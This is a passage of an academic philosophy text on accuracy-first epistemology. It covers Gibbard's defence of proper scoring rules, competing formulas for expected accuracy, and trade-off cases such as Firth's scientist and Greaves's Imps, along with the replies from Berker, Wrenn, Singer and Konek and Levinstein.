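The third form, accuracy as a value to be promoted, most resembles the mathematics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one builds a theory of this kind by saying what is valuable for its own sake, ranking the options by how well they promote it, and then explaining how the ranking determines what is right. For a classic utilitarian, pleasure is the value and actions are the options, and an action is right if no alternative ranks higher. An accuracy-first epistemologist can replace pleasure with accuracy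 and actions with credence functions.

The difficulty is the word "conduce". Maitzen argued that if the goal is to have true beliefs and avoid false ones, adding a true belief always serves it and adding a false one always works against it. The encyclopedia points out that this is a mistake if consequences count, since a false belief might lead someone to many true ones later.

Isaac Levi's 1967 theory of when scientists should accept a hypothesis leaves out such consequences. Suppose that one hypothesis is both more probable and more informative than its rival, but a scientist can join a research project where she would learn a great deal only if she accepts the rival. On Levi's theory, she should still accept the better hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this restricted consequentialism, and counts it as goal-directed because accepting the better hypothesis "conduces"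 to epistemic value by being an instance of it.

Restricted consequentialism stretches the idea of a goal quite far. If a man says his goal is to be rich but refuses every investment because only the cash in his pocket today counts, it is hard to see how he is pursuing wealth. The view seems closer to the evaluative reading, on which accuracy ranks credal states and nobody has to produce more of it. Someone who wants to promote accuracy has to care about later consequences, and she has to say whether only her own accuracy counts or everybody's.

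### Gibbard's question

Allan Gibbard, in *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007), looks for a version of the goal reading that doesn't require anyone to have a literal aim. Beliefs can't aim at anything, and people mostly don't choose them. But a rational person's credences might still be the ones she would choose if she could choose them and cared only about the truth. Similarly, a soap bubble has the shape it would have if it were trying to minimise its surface area.

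To test this idea, Gibbard needs to define what it means to care only about the truth. For a single proposition, the natural definition is preferring a higher credence if the proposition is true and a lower one if it is false. The Brier and log scores fit this definition, but so does the linear penalty, |truth value − *q*|, which made certainty of rain look rational at a probability of 0.6.

With the linear penalty, the idea fails. If someone's credence in X is *p*, her expected linear penalty for a credence of *q* is

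*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

The expected penalty is a straight line in *q*, with its lowest point at *q* = 1 when *p* is above 0.5 and at *q* = 0 when *p* is below 0.5. Someone who is 0.7 confident expects a penalty of 0.42 from her own credence but only 0.30 from being certain, so she would choose to be certain. Yet 0.7 may be exactly what her evidence supports. If so, she would give up a rational credence even though she cares only about the truth.

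An obvious response is that the linear penalty is a bad measure of accuracy. Joyce's argument for strict propriety excludes it, because a person with the plainly rational credence of 1/6 in rolling a six would expect a lower penalty with a credence of 0. This works if the task is to find a measure that fits the credences we already regard as rational. On the goal reading, however, the argument is nearly circular, because it uses the rationality of 1/6 to help determine the goal that was supposed to explain why 1/6 is rational.

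Gibbard instead appeals to the fact that people act on their credences. A credence is valuable as a guide if acting on it tends to get a person what she wants. His argument is more general, but a simple case shows how it works. A ticket pays $1 if X is true and nothing otherwise. Its price *c* could be anything from 0 to 1 dollar, with every price equally likely, and a person who acts on credence *q* buys the ticket whenever *c* is below *q*. Averaged over the possible prices, her gain is

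∫ (1 − *c*) d*c* from 0 to *q*, which is *q* − *q*²/2, if X is true, and

−∫ *c* d*c* from 0 to *q*, which is −*q*²/2, if X is false.

If her actual credence is *p*, her expected gain from acting on *q* is *pq* − *q*²/2. The slope with respect to *q* is *p* − *q*, so the best credence to act on is *p* itself. For example, if she is 0.7 confident, her expected gain is 0.245 from acting on 0.7, but 0.24 from acting on 0.6 or 0.8.

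| Credence *q* | Expected linear penalty | Expected gain from tickets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $0.225 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | $0.245 |
| 1 | 0.30 | $0.200 |

Certainty looks best under the linear penalty, but it is the worst of the three for deciding which tickets to buy. If she were certain, she would pay 95 cents for a ticket that she now thinks is worth 70 cents.

The gains are half the Brier penalties with the sign reversed, plus a constant of 1/2 when X is true. Horowitz's coins gave the Brier score through nearly the same integral. If some prices are more common than others, the resulting measure is different but still strictly proper, as long as no range of prices is impossible. If tickets never cost between 60 and 80 cents, credences of 0.65 and 0.75 lead to the same purchases, so they are equally good guides.

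So rational credences do look as if a person had chosen them for a purpose, but the purpose is a practical one, good guidance. This is awkward for the accuracy-first programme, because Joyce had set the Dutch book argument aside on the grounds that losing money is a practical failing, and here the argument again depends on money (or whatever else the person wants) instead of concern for truth. An accuracy-first epistemologist could reply that the tickets only help to pick out the right measure of accuracy, and that once we have it we can value accuracy for its own sake. But she would then need some other reason to think that a pure lover of truth would use that measure and not the linear one.

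Gibbard's proposal has limits of its own. Many credences never guide action, such as a person's credence that the number of stars in some distant galaxy is even. For these, he has to rely on choices that the person might have faced. Passing his test may also be necessary for a credence to be rational, but it is not sufficient, because every credence function that obeys the probability axioms passes. Someone who is 0.99 confident, against all the evidence, that the moon landings were fake will still expect that credence to be her best guide.

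### Three ways to compute expected accuracy

Gibbard's person compares the credences she might have by their expected penalty or gain. Even after she has settled on a measure, she can compute this expectation in more than one way.

Let *b* be her present credence function, *c* one that she might adopt, and *A* the proposition that she adopts *c*. A world *w* settles the truth value of every proposition that *c* is about, and *I*(*c*, *w*) is the penalty for *c* in *w*. Each expected penalty below is a sum over all the worlds.

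- Unconditional: Σ *b*(*w*) × *I*(*c*, *w*)
- Evidential: Σ *b*(*w* | *A*) × *I*(*c*, *w*)
- Causal: Σ *b*(*w* ‖ *A*) × *I*(*c*, *w*)

The three formulas use the same penalties but different weights. In the unconditional formula, the weights are her present credences in the worlds. In the evidential formula, the weight *b*(*w* | *A*) is her credence in *w* on the supposition that she in fact adopts *c*. In the causal formula, the weight *b*(*w* ‖ *A*) is her credence that *w* would be the actual world if she *were* to adopt *c*.

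Konek and Levinstein use a well-known example to show how evidential and causal weights differ. Kennedy is dead, so if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else almost certainly did. But someone who thinks that Oswald acted alone will also think that if Oswald *hadn't* killed Kennedy, nobody else would have. The supposition is the same in both sentences, but the credence that someone else killed Kennedy is near 1 in the first and near 0 in the second.

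They also describe a man with amnesia who wakes on a rooftop with a rifle, while three government snipers prepare to shoot a despot in the square below. Without extra security, each sniper has a 90% chance of hitting the despot, and the man has a 75% chance. With extra security, the chances fall to 20% for each sniper and 1% for the man. His shot would slightly raise the chance of the despot's death either way, from 99.9% to 99.98% without extra security and from 48.8% to 49.3% with it. But he thinks that if he has the nerve to shoot, he is probably a careless vigilante whose plot the security team has already discovered.

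Suppose that his credence in extra security is 0.5, and that it would rise to 0.9 if he learned that he was going to shoot. His credence that the despot would die if he were to shoot is about 0.746, slightly above his credence of 0.744 that the despot would die if he held his fire. But his credence that the despot will die, *given* that he shoots, is only about 0.54. Shooting would make the despot's death slightly more likely, but it is also evidence that there is extra security and therefore that the despot will survive.

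Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, computes the causal expectation differently. Carr divides the possibilities into complete hypotheses about what depends causally on the person's present acts, works out how accurate *c* would be under each hypothesis if the person adopted *c*, and weights the results by the person's credences in the hypotheses. This is still a way of judging an act by what it would bring about.

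Decision theorists have good reasons to avoid the unconditional formula when an act affects the outcome. For example, a student might value passing an exam after a relaxing week at 10, passing after a week of study at 8, failing after relaxing at 2, and failing after study at 0. Relaxing is better by 2 whether she passes or fails, so if she uses the same probability of passing for both options, she will relax, whatever that probability is. But if she has a 90% chance of passing when she studies and a 30% chance when she relaxes, studying is worth 7.2 and relaxing only 4.4. Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory uses unconditional probabilities, and according to Konek and Levinstein it comes with a tacit warning to apply it only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on the acts.

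They add that early accuracy-first work assumed the same kind of independence. For example, the calculation behind strict propriety minimized the expected penalty by varying *q* while holding *p* fixed, which makes sense if the person's credence has no bearing on whether X is true.

In most everyday cases the three sums are equal, whatever the inaccuracy measure. Someone who is 0.7 confident of rain tomorrow can't change the weather by becoming more or less confident, and she doesn't treat her own confidence as further evidence about it. So *b*(*w*), *b*(*w* | *A*) and *b*(*w* ‖ *A*) are the same number for every world.

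If accuracy is a goal and credences are good when having them serves it, we should compute expected accuracy with the evidential or the causal formula, since both take into account that the person has the credences. The unconditional formula fits the evaluative reading better, because it compares *c* with the world as she now takes it to be, whether or not she would hold *c* in that world. But in ordinary cases, such as credences about the weather, a person who pursues accuracy and a person who merely grades credences for accuracy will prefer the same ones, so these cases can't show whether the goal reading is correct.

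Carr argues that epistemic utility theorists have been using "expected accuracy" to mean the unconditional quantity, and that this isn't the expected accuracy of adopting a credence in any conventional sense. She thinks they still need to explain why it matters, whereas Konek and Levinstein defend it as the right way to judge credal states. The question also arises in ordinary cases. Carr points out that a person's credences about her own future actions are usually evidence about what she will do, and that her credences about the world determine how accurate her opinions about those credences are. In such cases the formulas can disagree, sometimes drastically.

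### Single credences and policies

So far the options have been credence functions that a person might hold at one time. But the options can also be policies for forming credences. Greaves and Wallace, for instance, ranked *updating rules* in their argument for conditionalization. A rule tells a person which credences to have after each piece of evidence she might receive. If *E*(*w*) is the evidence that she gets in world *w*, and *r* is a rule, then the expected penalty of the rule is

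Σ *b*(*w*) × *I*(*r*(*E*(*w*)), *w*).

A good policy for updating credences can produce an inaccurate credence in a particular case. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have a certain disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A doctor who conditionalizes has credence 0.47 in the disease after a positive result and about 0.02 after a negative one. Before the test, her expected Brier penalty is 0.062 if she plans to conditionalize and 0.09 if she plans to ignore the result and stay at 0.1. But if a patient has the disease and tests negative, conditionalizing gives her a penalty of 0.95, while ignoring the test would give her only 0.81.

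Nobody would call the first doctor's credence irrational. One explanation is that it was rational because it came from the best policy available. Philosophers call this view indirect consequentialism because it judges a credence by the rule or process that produced it. Direct consequentialism judges each credence by its own contribution to the goal. A direct consequentialist can also defend the doctor, because a credence of 0.02 had the lowest *expected* penalty given the negative result.

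Talk of goals suits policies better than single credences. The doctor can't decide to be 0.47 confident, but she can decide which tests to order and how to read them, and a hospital can adopt a protocol because it expects the protocol to make diagnoses more accurate. If credences have accuracy as their function, that too seems to be a matter of policy, since a function belongs to the system that produces the credences. Just as a healthy heart sometimes skips a beat, a system with this function can produce some inaccurate credences.

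The indirect view shares a familiar weakness with moral theories on which people should follow the best general rules. Suppose the doctor can tell that following her usual policy will make her less accurate about one patient. If accuracy is the point of the policy, it is hard to see why she should stick to it. She could add an exception for such patients, but if she keeps adding exceptions, she will end up judging credences one by one.

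Moving to policies doesn't remove the problem of dependence either. The formula for the expected penalty of a rule uses the unconditional weights *b*(*w*), so it assumes that what is true doesn't depend on her choice of rule. This assumption is reasonable for the hospital's test, because whether each patient has the disease is settled before the doctor reads the result. It would be less reasonable for a prognosis if patients recover more often when their doctor is confident that they will.

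## What do epistemic trade-off cases show?

When a doctor's confidence helps her patient recover, her credence affects the fact that it is about, and the usual arithmetic of accuracy changes. If a proposition has chance *c* of being true and a person has credence *x* in it, her expected Brier penalty has the familiar form

(*x* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

The second term depends on how unpredictable the outcome is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain to happen or certain not to. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather can reduce only the first term, which she does by following her evidence. But someone whose credence influences the chances may also be able to reduce the second term, by making outcomes easier to predict.

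Philosophers use epistemic trade-off cases to test whether accuracy can be a goal. In some of these cases, a bad credence about one matter makes credences about other matters more accurate. Wrenn, in *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, calls these cross-propositional trade-offs, and uses "epistemic self-promotion" for cases in which a credence improves its own accuracy.

### The scientist who needs a grant

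Roderick Firth described the best-known trade-off in the late 1970s. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker 2013) uses a version by Richard Fumerton. A scientist has concluded, after long and careful thought, that God doesn't exist. The only organisation that might fund her work gives grants only to believers, and she lies so badly that she could convince its review board only if she really believed. With the grant, she would form many new true beliefs and correct many false ones on matters of great intellectual importance.

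Berker expects most people to agree that she would not be justified, reasonable or rational if she came to believe in God for this reason. Yet the belief would greatly advance the goal of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

The case also works for credences. Suppose the scientist has credence 0.05 that God exists, and credence 0.5 in each hypothesis she wants to investigate. She expects the research to leave her 95% confident in an answer to each question, and expects that answer to be right in 95% of cases. If she raises her credence in God to 0.95, her expected Brier penalty for that proposition goes up by (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.81. Investigating a hypothesis reduces her expected penalty for it from 0.25 to 0.0475, a reduction of 0.2025. Four hypotheses exactly offset the increase, and a hundred far outweigh it.

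The epistemic gains in these cases all come later. Richard Foley describes the epistemic goal as *now* believing what is true and *now* not believing what is false, which would exclude the scientist's future discoveries. Berker finds the restriction poorly motivated, since it's unclear why someone who values true beliefs should value only her present ones. He adds that deliberation takes time, and a person thinking about a hard question wants to get it right eventually.

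### Emily and the children

Foley's restriction doesn't help with a case that Hilary Greaves describes in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), known as Imps. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. Each of them will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that no child is there, they will all come out. (Greaves allows any number of children in the summerhouse.)

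Emily knows how the children decide, so for any *x* she can match her credences about the other ten to the chances. The expected Brier penalty for each of them is then

(1 − 0.5*x*) × 0.5*x* = 0.5*x* − 0.25*x*².

For all ten, this is 5*x* − 2.5*x*². The child in front of her really is there, so her penalty for that proposition is (1 − *x*)², or 1 − 2*x* + *x*². The total is

1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*².

The slope is 3 − 3*x*, which is positive for every *x* below 1, so the total rises from 1 at *x* = 0, where Emily is certain that nobody is there, to 2.5 at *x* = 1, where she fully believes what she sees.

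The log score does not prevent this. It gives an infinite penalty to credence 0 in a truth, but Emily can adopt a low credence above 0. With credence 0.06, her log penalty is about 2.8 for the child in front of her and 1.3 in total for the other ten.

| Credence in the child | Brier, child | Brier, ten others | Brier, total | Log, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 6.9 |
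| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 | 6.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The case uses ten children in the summerhouse, but five are enough. With four, the total Brier penalty is 1 whatever Emily's credence is. With five or more, she gets a lower Brier penalty by denying what she sees. She can also improve her log score by giving up her certainty once there are five.

Emily holds all eleven credences at the same time, so a goal of being accurate *now* still favours the denial. She makes the ten children predictable by adopting a plainly wrong credence about the eleventh, without learning anything. If she instead asked the children what they planned to do, she might also end up with accurate credences about them, but through evidence.

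The causal and evidential formulas for expected accuracy both give these totals, because Emily knows that her credence influences what the children do. The unconditional formula instead uses her present credences as fixed weights, so if she starts with credence 1 in the child she sees and 0.5 in each of the others, it gives those credences the highest expected accuracy. But, as we saw, the goal reading requires one of the first two formulas.

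### Leap and Promotion

Greaves also describes cases that involve only one proposition. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he jumps with credence *x* that he will succeed, his chance of success is *x*. His credence therefore matches the chance whatever it is, and only the second term of the penalty is left:

*x*(1 − *x*).

This is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1, and more than 0 in between. Bob will make it if he is certain that he will, and he will fall if he is certain of that. Either way his credence is perfectly accurate, so if accuracy is all he wants, he should be indifferent between the two. Carr's example of a person about to attempt a handstand has the same structure.

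Leap is a less obvious counterexample than Imps, because Bob doesn't go against his evidence by becoming certain. But if Bob is 50% confident, he knows his own chances exactly, yet his expected penalty is 0.25, the highest possible. The goal reading then has the odd result that he should get rid of his doubt, even though it is accurate.

In Promotion, Alice is hoping for a better job, and her boss is more likely to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is *x*, her chance of promotion is 1 − *x*. Her expected penalty is

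(2*x* − 1)² + *x*(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x* + 3*x*².

Expected inaccuracy is lowest, at 0.25, when *x* = 0.5. That is also the only credence that matches the chance. If Alice had credence 0.3, her chance would be 0.7. If she noticed this and moved to 0.7, her chance would drop to 0.3. So in this case the goal of accuracy and the evidence favour the same credence.

They agree only because of the numbers. Suppose the boss is half as sensitive, so that Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − 0.5*x*. Now the credence that matches the chance is 2/3, with an expected penalty of 0.222. But at 0.625 her expected penalty is slightly lower, at 0.219. Her chance is then 0.6875, so her credence is a little too low, but the outcome is also a little more predictable, and that more than makes up for the mismatch. If accuracy is her goal, she should keep a credence of 0.625 while knowing that the chance is 0.6875.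 (Michael Caie has used a self-referential proposition to turn this kind of conflict against Probabilism itself.)

### Berker's argument

Berker argues that cases like Firth's reveal a structural flaw in a family of theories he calls teleological. These theories rank beliefs, or ways of forming them, by how well they promote epistemic value, and then use the ranking to determine which beliefs are justified.

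Trade-offs arise in the ranking because a single belief can promote one end and frustrate another. Most such theories settle the conflict by adding up the gains and losses, so a large enough gain in truth elsewhere can outweigh any loss on the proposition in question. In ethics, the same structure seems to allow a doctor to kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. John Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, and Berker similarly complains that teleologists ignore "the epistemic separateness of propositions". He holds that whether a belief is justified never depends on how it affects a person's true and false beliefs about *other* propositions. He grants that some trade-offs between people are acceptable, but says "there is no wiggle room" in epistemology.

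The argument targets the version of the goal reading on which accuracy is a value to promote. Berker says that this view neither follows from nor implies the idea that belief by its nature aims at truth. Similarly, a utilitarian who thinks that we should promote pleasure needn't think that every action aims at pleasure. So the argument doesn't affect the constitutive-norm reading. It also doesn't affect the evaluative reading, as long as that reading only ranks credal states by accuracy and doesn't add that people should do whatever brings about the most accurate ones. The reply that separates a credal state from its adoption relies on this difference between ranking states and promoting them.

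Berker thinks that refusing to count what a belief promotes creates a problem. If a belief can serve the goal of truth only by being true, then the justified beliefs will be the true ones, including lucky guesses. An accuracy-first epistemologist can avoid this by assessing a credence by its expected accuracy instead of its actual accuracy, but she then has to say which expectation she means.

Some of Berker's cases lose their force when we replace full beliefs with credences. In one, a man is puzzled by a paradox made up of three equally plausible propositions that can't all be true. He has excellent evidence that exactly one is false. He gives up after a few minutes and goes back to believing all three. He then has two true beliefs and one false one, which looks like a net gain, although he ought to suspend judgment. Berker uses the case against people who count only present beliefs and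 exclude anything a belief causes.

Under the Brier score, certainty in all three propositions gets a penalty of 1. A credence of 2/3 in each gets 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9, or about 0.67. So someone who wants accuracy should spread her doubt evenly, just as the evidence supports.

Another of Berker's characters picks petals from a daisy and concludes that a woman loves him. He is very good at introspection, so he forms a huge number of true beliefs about what he believes and how he came to believe it. These true beliefs are supposed to make up for the one badly formed belief. But if he had stayed undecided about the woman, he could have been just as accurate about his own indecision. When inaccuracy is penalized over a fixed list of propositions, having more to introspect about does not lower his penalty.

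Strictly proper measures already rule out these trades because the credences don't change the chances or later inquiry. The threat to accuracy-first epistemology therefore comes from cases like Firth's and Imps, where having a credence has further effects.

### Are propositions like people?

Piller (2016), in *How to Overstretch the Ethics-Epistemology Analogy*, criticizes the comparison with ethics. Unlike propositions, people can complain about how others treat them. Someone who promises to read a friend's paper has a duty to consider its propositions carefully, but he owes this duty to his friend, not to the propositions.

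Ethics and epistemology also differ in which trades they permit. Ethics often requires a small sacrifice for someone else's large benefit, as when a busy person should stop to check on a stranger who has fallen over. But Piller says that no promise of a philosophical insight could justify giving up a belief about whether there is milk in the fridge. Ethics also lets people trade off costs and benefits within their own lives, for instance by paying for a new heating system to get lower bills. Piller finds no counterpart to this in the justification of beliefs. If epistemology forbids every such trade, the reason can't be the one that leads ethics to forbid only some trades between people.

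Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism: Haters Gonna Hate*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the comparison, because even the strongest defenders of the separateness of persons accept some trade-offs. Rawls allows inequalities of wealth only if they help the worst off, so better-off people sometimes have to give up gains. A total ban would forbid giving one person a short, mild headache to save five billion lives. So if the separateness of propositions resembles the separateness of persons, it should allow some trade-offs too. If it doesn't, Berker needs to explain what it is, and he can't just define it as a ban on trade-offs without assuming what he wants to prove.

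These are good objections to the analogy with ethics, but Emily's denial that there is a child in front of her doesn't look any more reasonable without the analogy. Berker's argument depends more on the verdict about cases like hers than on the analogy.

Piller accepts that the benefits of a belief don't justify it, and offers a simpler explanation. To believe something is to take it to be true, so a benefit that has no bearing on whether it is true can't be a reason to believe it. A belief that leads to other true beliefs is useful, but that doesn't make it true, even instrumentally. But people trade one epistemic good for another all the time when they decide what to do. For example, someone who repeats a long number aloud to remember it may miss what a friend is trying to tell him.

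With some adjustment, this works for credences. The behaviour of the ten children gives Emily no reason to doubt that the eleventh is there. Alice's credence of 0.625 is also ruled out, because she would be treating promotion as less likely than she knows it to be. Piller also allows for some self-fulfilling beliefs. A man who plans to be in London tomorrow can reasonably believe he will be there, partly because the belief helps him carry out the plan. A man with a deadly virus who doesn't think optimism kills viruses can't reason this way about his recovery. Bob is more like the traveller, since he knows that his confidence will get him across.

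Piller rightly says that consequentialists can accept this explanation too. But the explanation relies on what believing is, and a theorist who accepts it no longer needs the goal of accuracy to explain why Emily should believe her eyes. That supports the constitutive-norm reading more than the goal reading.

### Counting only the proposition believed

A teleologist could instead limit the goal, judging a credence in a proposition only by its effect on accuracy about that same proposition. The scientist's discoveries then no longer count in favour of her belief in God. Emily's penalty for her credence about the child is (1 − *x*)², which is lowest at *x* = 1, so she should believe what she sees.

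Berker discusses this proposal in a companion paper, *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013), which Wrenn and Piller both quote. In his counterexample, Jane's doctors give her only a few weeks to live. She doesn't know it, but she has a 90% chance of recovery if she believes she will recover, and a 10% chance if she doesn't. Believing she will recover makes the belief more likely to be true, but Berker insists that this doesn't justify it.

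Jane's case is less of a problem for the proposal when we consider credences. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.09 whether she has credence 0.9 and a 90% chance of recovery or credence 0.1 and a 10% chance. Optimism would be much better for her health, but no better for her accuracy. She also doesn't know about the effect, so from her perspective she does best to trust her doctors.

Leap is a more direct counterexample to the proposal. It involves only one proposition, and Bob knows exactly how his credence affects it. If Bob is 50% confident, he can reduce his expected penalty from 0.25 to 0 by becoming certain that the proposition is true or that it is false, so he still has to treat certainty as an improvement. In the version of Promotion with the less sensitive boss, Alice should even prefer a credence that she knows doesn't match the chance. Neither case involves a trade between propositions,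 so a ban on such trades doesn't rule out either one.

It is also hard to see why someone who aims at accuracy would limit that aim in this way. If she wants accurate credences about eleven children, she should care about the accuracy of her credences about ten of them when she decides what to think about the eleventh.

### Judging methods by the questions they answer

Another way to keep accuracy as a goal is to apply it to methods of forming beliefs. According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Wrenn defends a version of this view. In Wrenn's retelling of Firth's case, Carrie the chemist might go back to the arguments about God with an open mind and find that they convince her, in which case her belief would be justified. Or she might go to a megachurch and listen to evangelical radio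 because she knows that she tends to believe whatever enthusiastic people keep telling her. That is an unreliable way to form beliefs, so her belief would be unjustified however much chemistry she went on to discover.

Truth is still the goal on this view, because it determines which methods are good. Wrenn can also say that Carrie's belief is good in that it is useful for her later inquiries, but bad in that it comes from a bad method. Wrenn thinks the mistake is to treat the question of what to believe like the practical question of what to do.

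Berker replies that trade-offs reappear inside the methods. Imagine a man who answers "not prime" whenever he wonders whether a number is prime. About 8% of the numbers below a million are prime, and the proportion falls as numbers get larger, so his method is very reliable. Yet his belief that 7 is not prime is plainly unjustified. The method produces a false belief about 7 in exchange for many true beliefs about other numbers.

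Wrenn strengthens the example before answering it. Whenever Debbie wonders whether a number is prime, a strange module in her mind makes her believe that it isn't, and also gives her 99 true beliefs about other numbers that aren't prime, so at least 99% of the beliefs it produces are true. Wrenn proposes counting only a method's answers to the questions the person asks, and comparing the method with others available to her. The 99 extra beliefs don't count, since Debbie never asked about those numbers. If she knows how to test a number by dividing it by smaller ones, that method is better, so she isn't justified in relying on the module. If she has no better method, Wrenn is willing to say that her belief could be justified.

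Restricting attention to the questions asked is a natural idea, because people usually choose methods to answer questions. It also gives a sensible result in Imps if Emily asks only whether there is a child in front of her, since looking is more reliable than denying what she sees.

But Emily might want to know, for each of the eleven children, whether that child will be on the grass a minute from now. Suppose the child in front of her will stay. If she denies that there is a child in front of her and predicts that the others will come out, she gets ten of the eleven answers right. If she trusts her eyes, she gets the first answer right and, on average, five of the other ten. For this set of questions, denying what she sees is the *more* reliable method, and the extra correct answers all matter because she wanted to know about every child.

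Wrenn says that a belief is justified relative to a range of questions, so one could accept that Emily's denial is justified relative to the eleven questions and unjustified relative to the one. But it would be strange if she could become justified in denying that there is a child in front of her just by getting curious about the summerhouse. Wrenn could require that a method answer each question separately, but that would bring back the separateness of propositions as a rule about methods.

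Wrenn denies that a belief is unjustified just because it is self-promoting, meaning that it helps make itself true. In two examples Wrenn takes from Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn, a judge's belief that she will sentence a prisoner can help bring about the sentence, and a priest's belief that he will marry a couple can help bring about the wedding. But if Jane believes through wishful thinking that she will recover, her method is unreliable and her belief is unjustified. Wrenn adds that if optimism doubled her chance of recovery from one in a million to two in a million, it would not come close to justifying the belief.

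This is a reasonable treatment of Jane, but it leaves Bob with two perfect methods. Before a jump of this kind, he can always be certain of success or always be certain of failure, and either way he will be right every time. Both certainties would be justified, and a credence of 0.5 would come from a worse method even though it matched the chance.

### Accepting the trade

Some philosophers accept that a trade can be permissible. Sharadin argues that our judgments about Firth's case mislead us because we look at the case on its own. Suppose the scientist is inept, and the grant would bring her only a few new truths about trivial matters. Believing in God to get the grant then seems even less reasonable than in the original case. But if she has less reason to believe in God when she is inept, she must have some reason to do so in the original case.

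The argument follows a pattern from Mark Schroeder. You see Tom Grabit hurry out of a library with a book hidden under his shirt, and then learn that he has an identical twin. You must still have some reason to think that Tom is the thief, even if it seems that you have none, because you would have less reason if you learned that there was a third identical sibling.

Sharadin concludes that Firth's scientist has *some* epistemic reason to believe in God, not that she should believe it all things considered. That is enough to contradict an absolute ban. But we can make a similar comparison with money. Someone who believes a falsehood for a dollar seems more foolish than someone who does it for a million, yet the million dollars is not an epistemic reason. In both comparisons we may be judging how much reason a person has to *get herself* to believe something. Sharadin's argument requires that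 the larger grant make the belief itself more reasonable, and the comparison doesn't settle whether it does.

Daniel Singer goes further in *How to Be an Epistemic Consequentialist* (2018). He says that consequentialists should offer a theory of *right* belief, and distinguish right belief from rational or justified belief. Ethical consequentialists make a similar distinction between doing the right thing and deserving praise for it. In his book *Right Belief and True Belief* (2023), Singer argues at length that what people should believe depends on what helps them have accurate beliefs. On a view like this, Emily's denial that there is a child in front of her can be right even if it is irrational. Our sense that something has gone wrong would be a response to the irrationality.

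The usual ethical examples of this distinction depend on ignorance. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug may do the wrong thing without being irrational, because she can't know that this patient will react badly. But Emily has all the relevant information. She can see the child, knows how the others decide, and can work out that her total expected penalty is 1 if she denies what she sees and 2.5 if she doesn't. If denying what she sees would still be irrational, it must violate some standard that doesn't come from promoting accuracy. Singer can accept that, since his theory is about right belief. An accuracy-first epistemologist would find it much harder to accept, because she wanted to explain what makes credences *rational*.

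## Can accuracy judge credences without being a goal?

Emily would lower her total penalty by denying that there is a child in front of her, and the goal reading has trouble explaining why she shouldn't. Konek and Levinstein use the evaluative reading, on which accuracy only ranks credal states, to reply to Greaves. They distinguish judging a credal state from judging the act of adopting it, and hold that only the first bears on whether Emily is rational.

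### The shopping list and the detective

The reply starts from an example that Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both pieces of paper say "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. The man's mistake is in what he picked up, so he wouldn't correct it by changing his list to "margarine". The detective should change "butter" to "margarine", though, because the mistake is in her record.

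Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit desires. Some philosophers, such as Michael Smith, explain this by people's tendency to drop beliefs they see are false but keep unsatisfied desires. Konek and Levinstein instead take Anscombe's example to be about value. They think an act is good to the extent that it makes the world satisfy the agent's desires, and a credal state is good to the extent that it fits the world.

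A credal state can also change the world, but on their view this doesn't add to its epistemic value. If God believes that there is light before there is any, the belief has no epistemic value, even if it is about to cause the light. Once the light appears, the belief has epistemic value only because it is accurate.

Konek and Levinstein don't use direction of fit to define belief and desire. So their view doesn't depend on the constitutive-norm reading.

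### Two kinds of value and two formulas

Konek and Levinstein use the same rule for acts and states, which is to prefer the option with the higher estimated value, but they assign value to the two differently. An act's value in a given world depends on how desirable that world is and on how much the act does to bring it about. They measure the second factor by the person's credence that the world would be actual if she performed the act, divided by her present credence in that world.

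For example, suppose the man on the rooftop has credence 0.3 in a world where he shoots and the despot dies despite the extra security. His credence in that world is 0.4 on the supposition that he were to shoot, and the world's desirability is 10. The value of shooting in that world is then (0.4/0.3) × 10, or about 13.3.

Now let the act be *A*, the adoption of a credence function *c*, by someone who has credence function *b* and cares only about accuracy. The value of the act in a world *w* is

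−[*b*(*w* ‖ *A*) / *b*(*w*)] × *I*(*c*, *w*).

To estimate this value, she multiplies it by *b*(*w*) and adds up the results for all worlds. The two occurrences of *b*(*w*) cancel, leaving −Σ *b*(*w* ‖ *A*) × *I*(*c*, *w*), the causal formula for expected accuracy. The value of the *state* in *w* is −*I*(*c*, *w*), because it doesn't include any contribution for bringing *w* about. Her estimate of the state's value is −Σ *b*(*w*) × *I*(*c*, *w*), which is the unconditional formula.

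The derivation gives the unconditional formula a rationale it lacked in early accuracy-first work. But this rationale depends on the claim that credal states have value in the way the detective's record does.

Konek and Levinstein also need to explain why the judgment of the act doesn't matter to epistemic rationality. They answer that we can judge *any* act by the accuracy it would produce. Reading your sister's diary might make your credences about her more accurate, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you leave it shut. They think adopting a credence is no different. Judging it by its results is a practical judgment, even if accuracy is the only result anyone cares about.

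Adopting a set of credences may not even have a single expected accuracy. Suppose Emily has two mental switches that would give her the same credences. If she uses the first, the children respond to her credence as before. If she uses the second, each child has a 50% chance of coming out, whatever she thinks. Her expected accuracy then depends on which switch she uses.

### Verdicts on Emily, Bob and Alice

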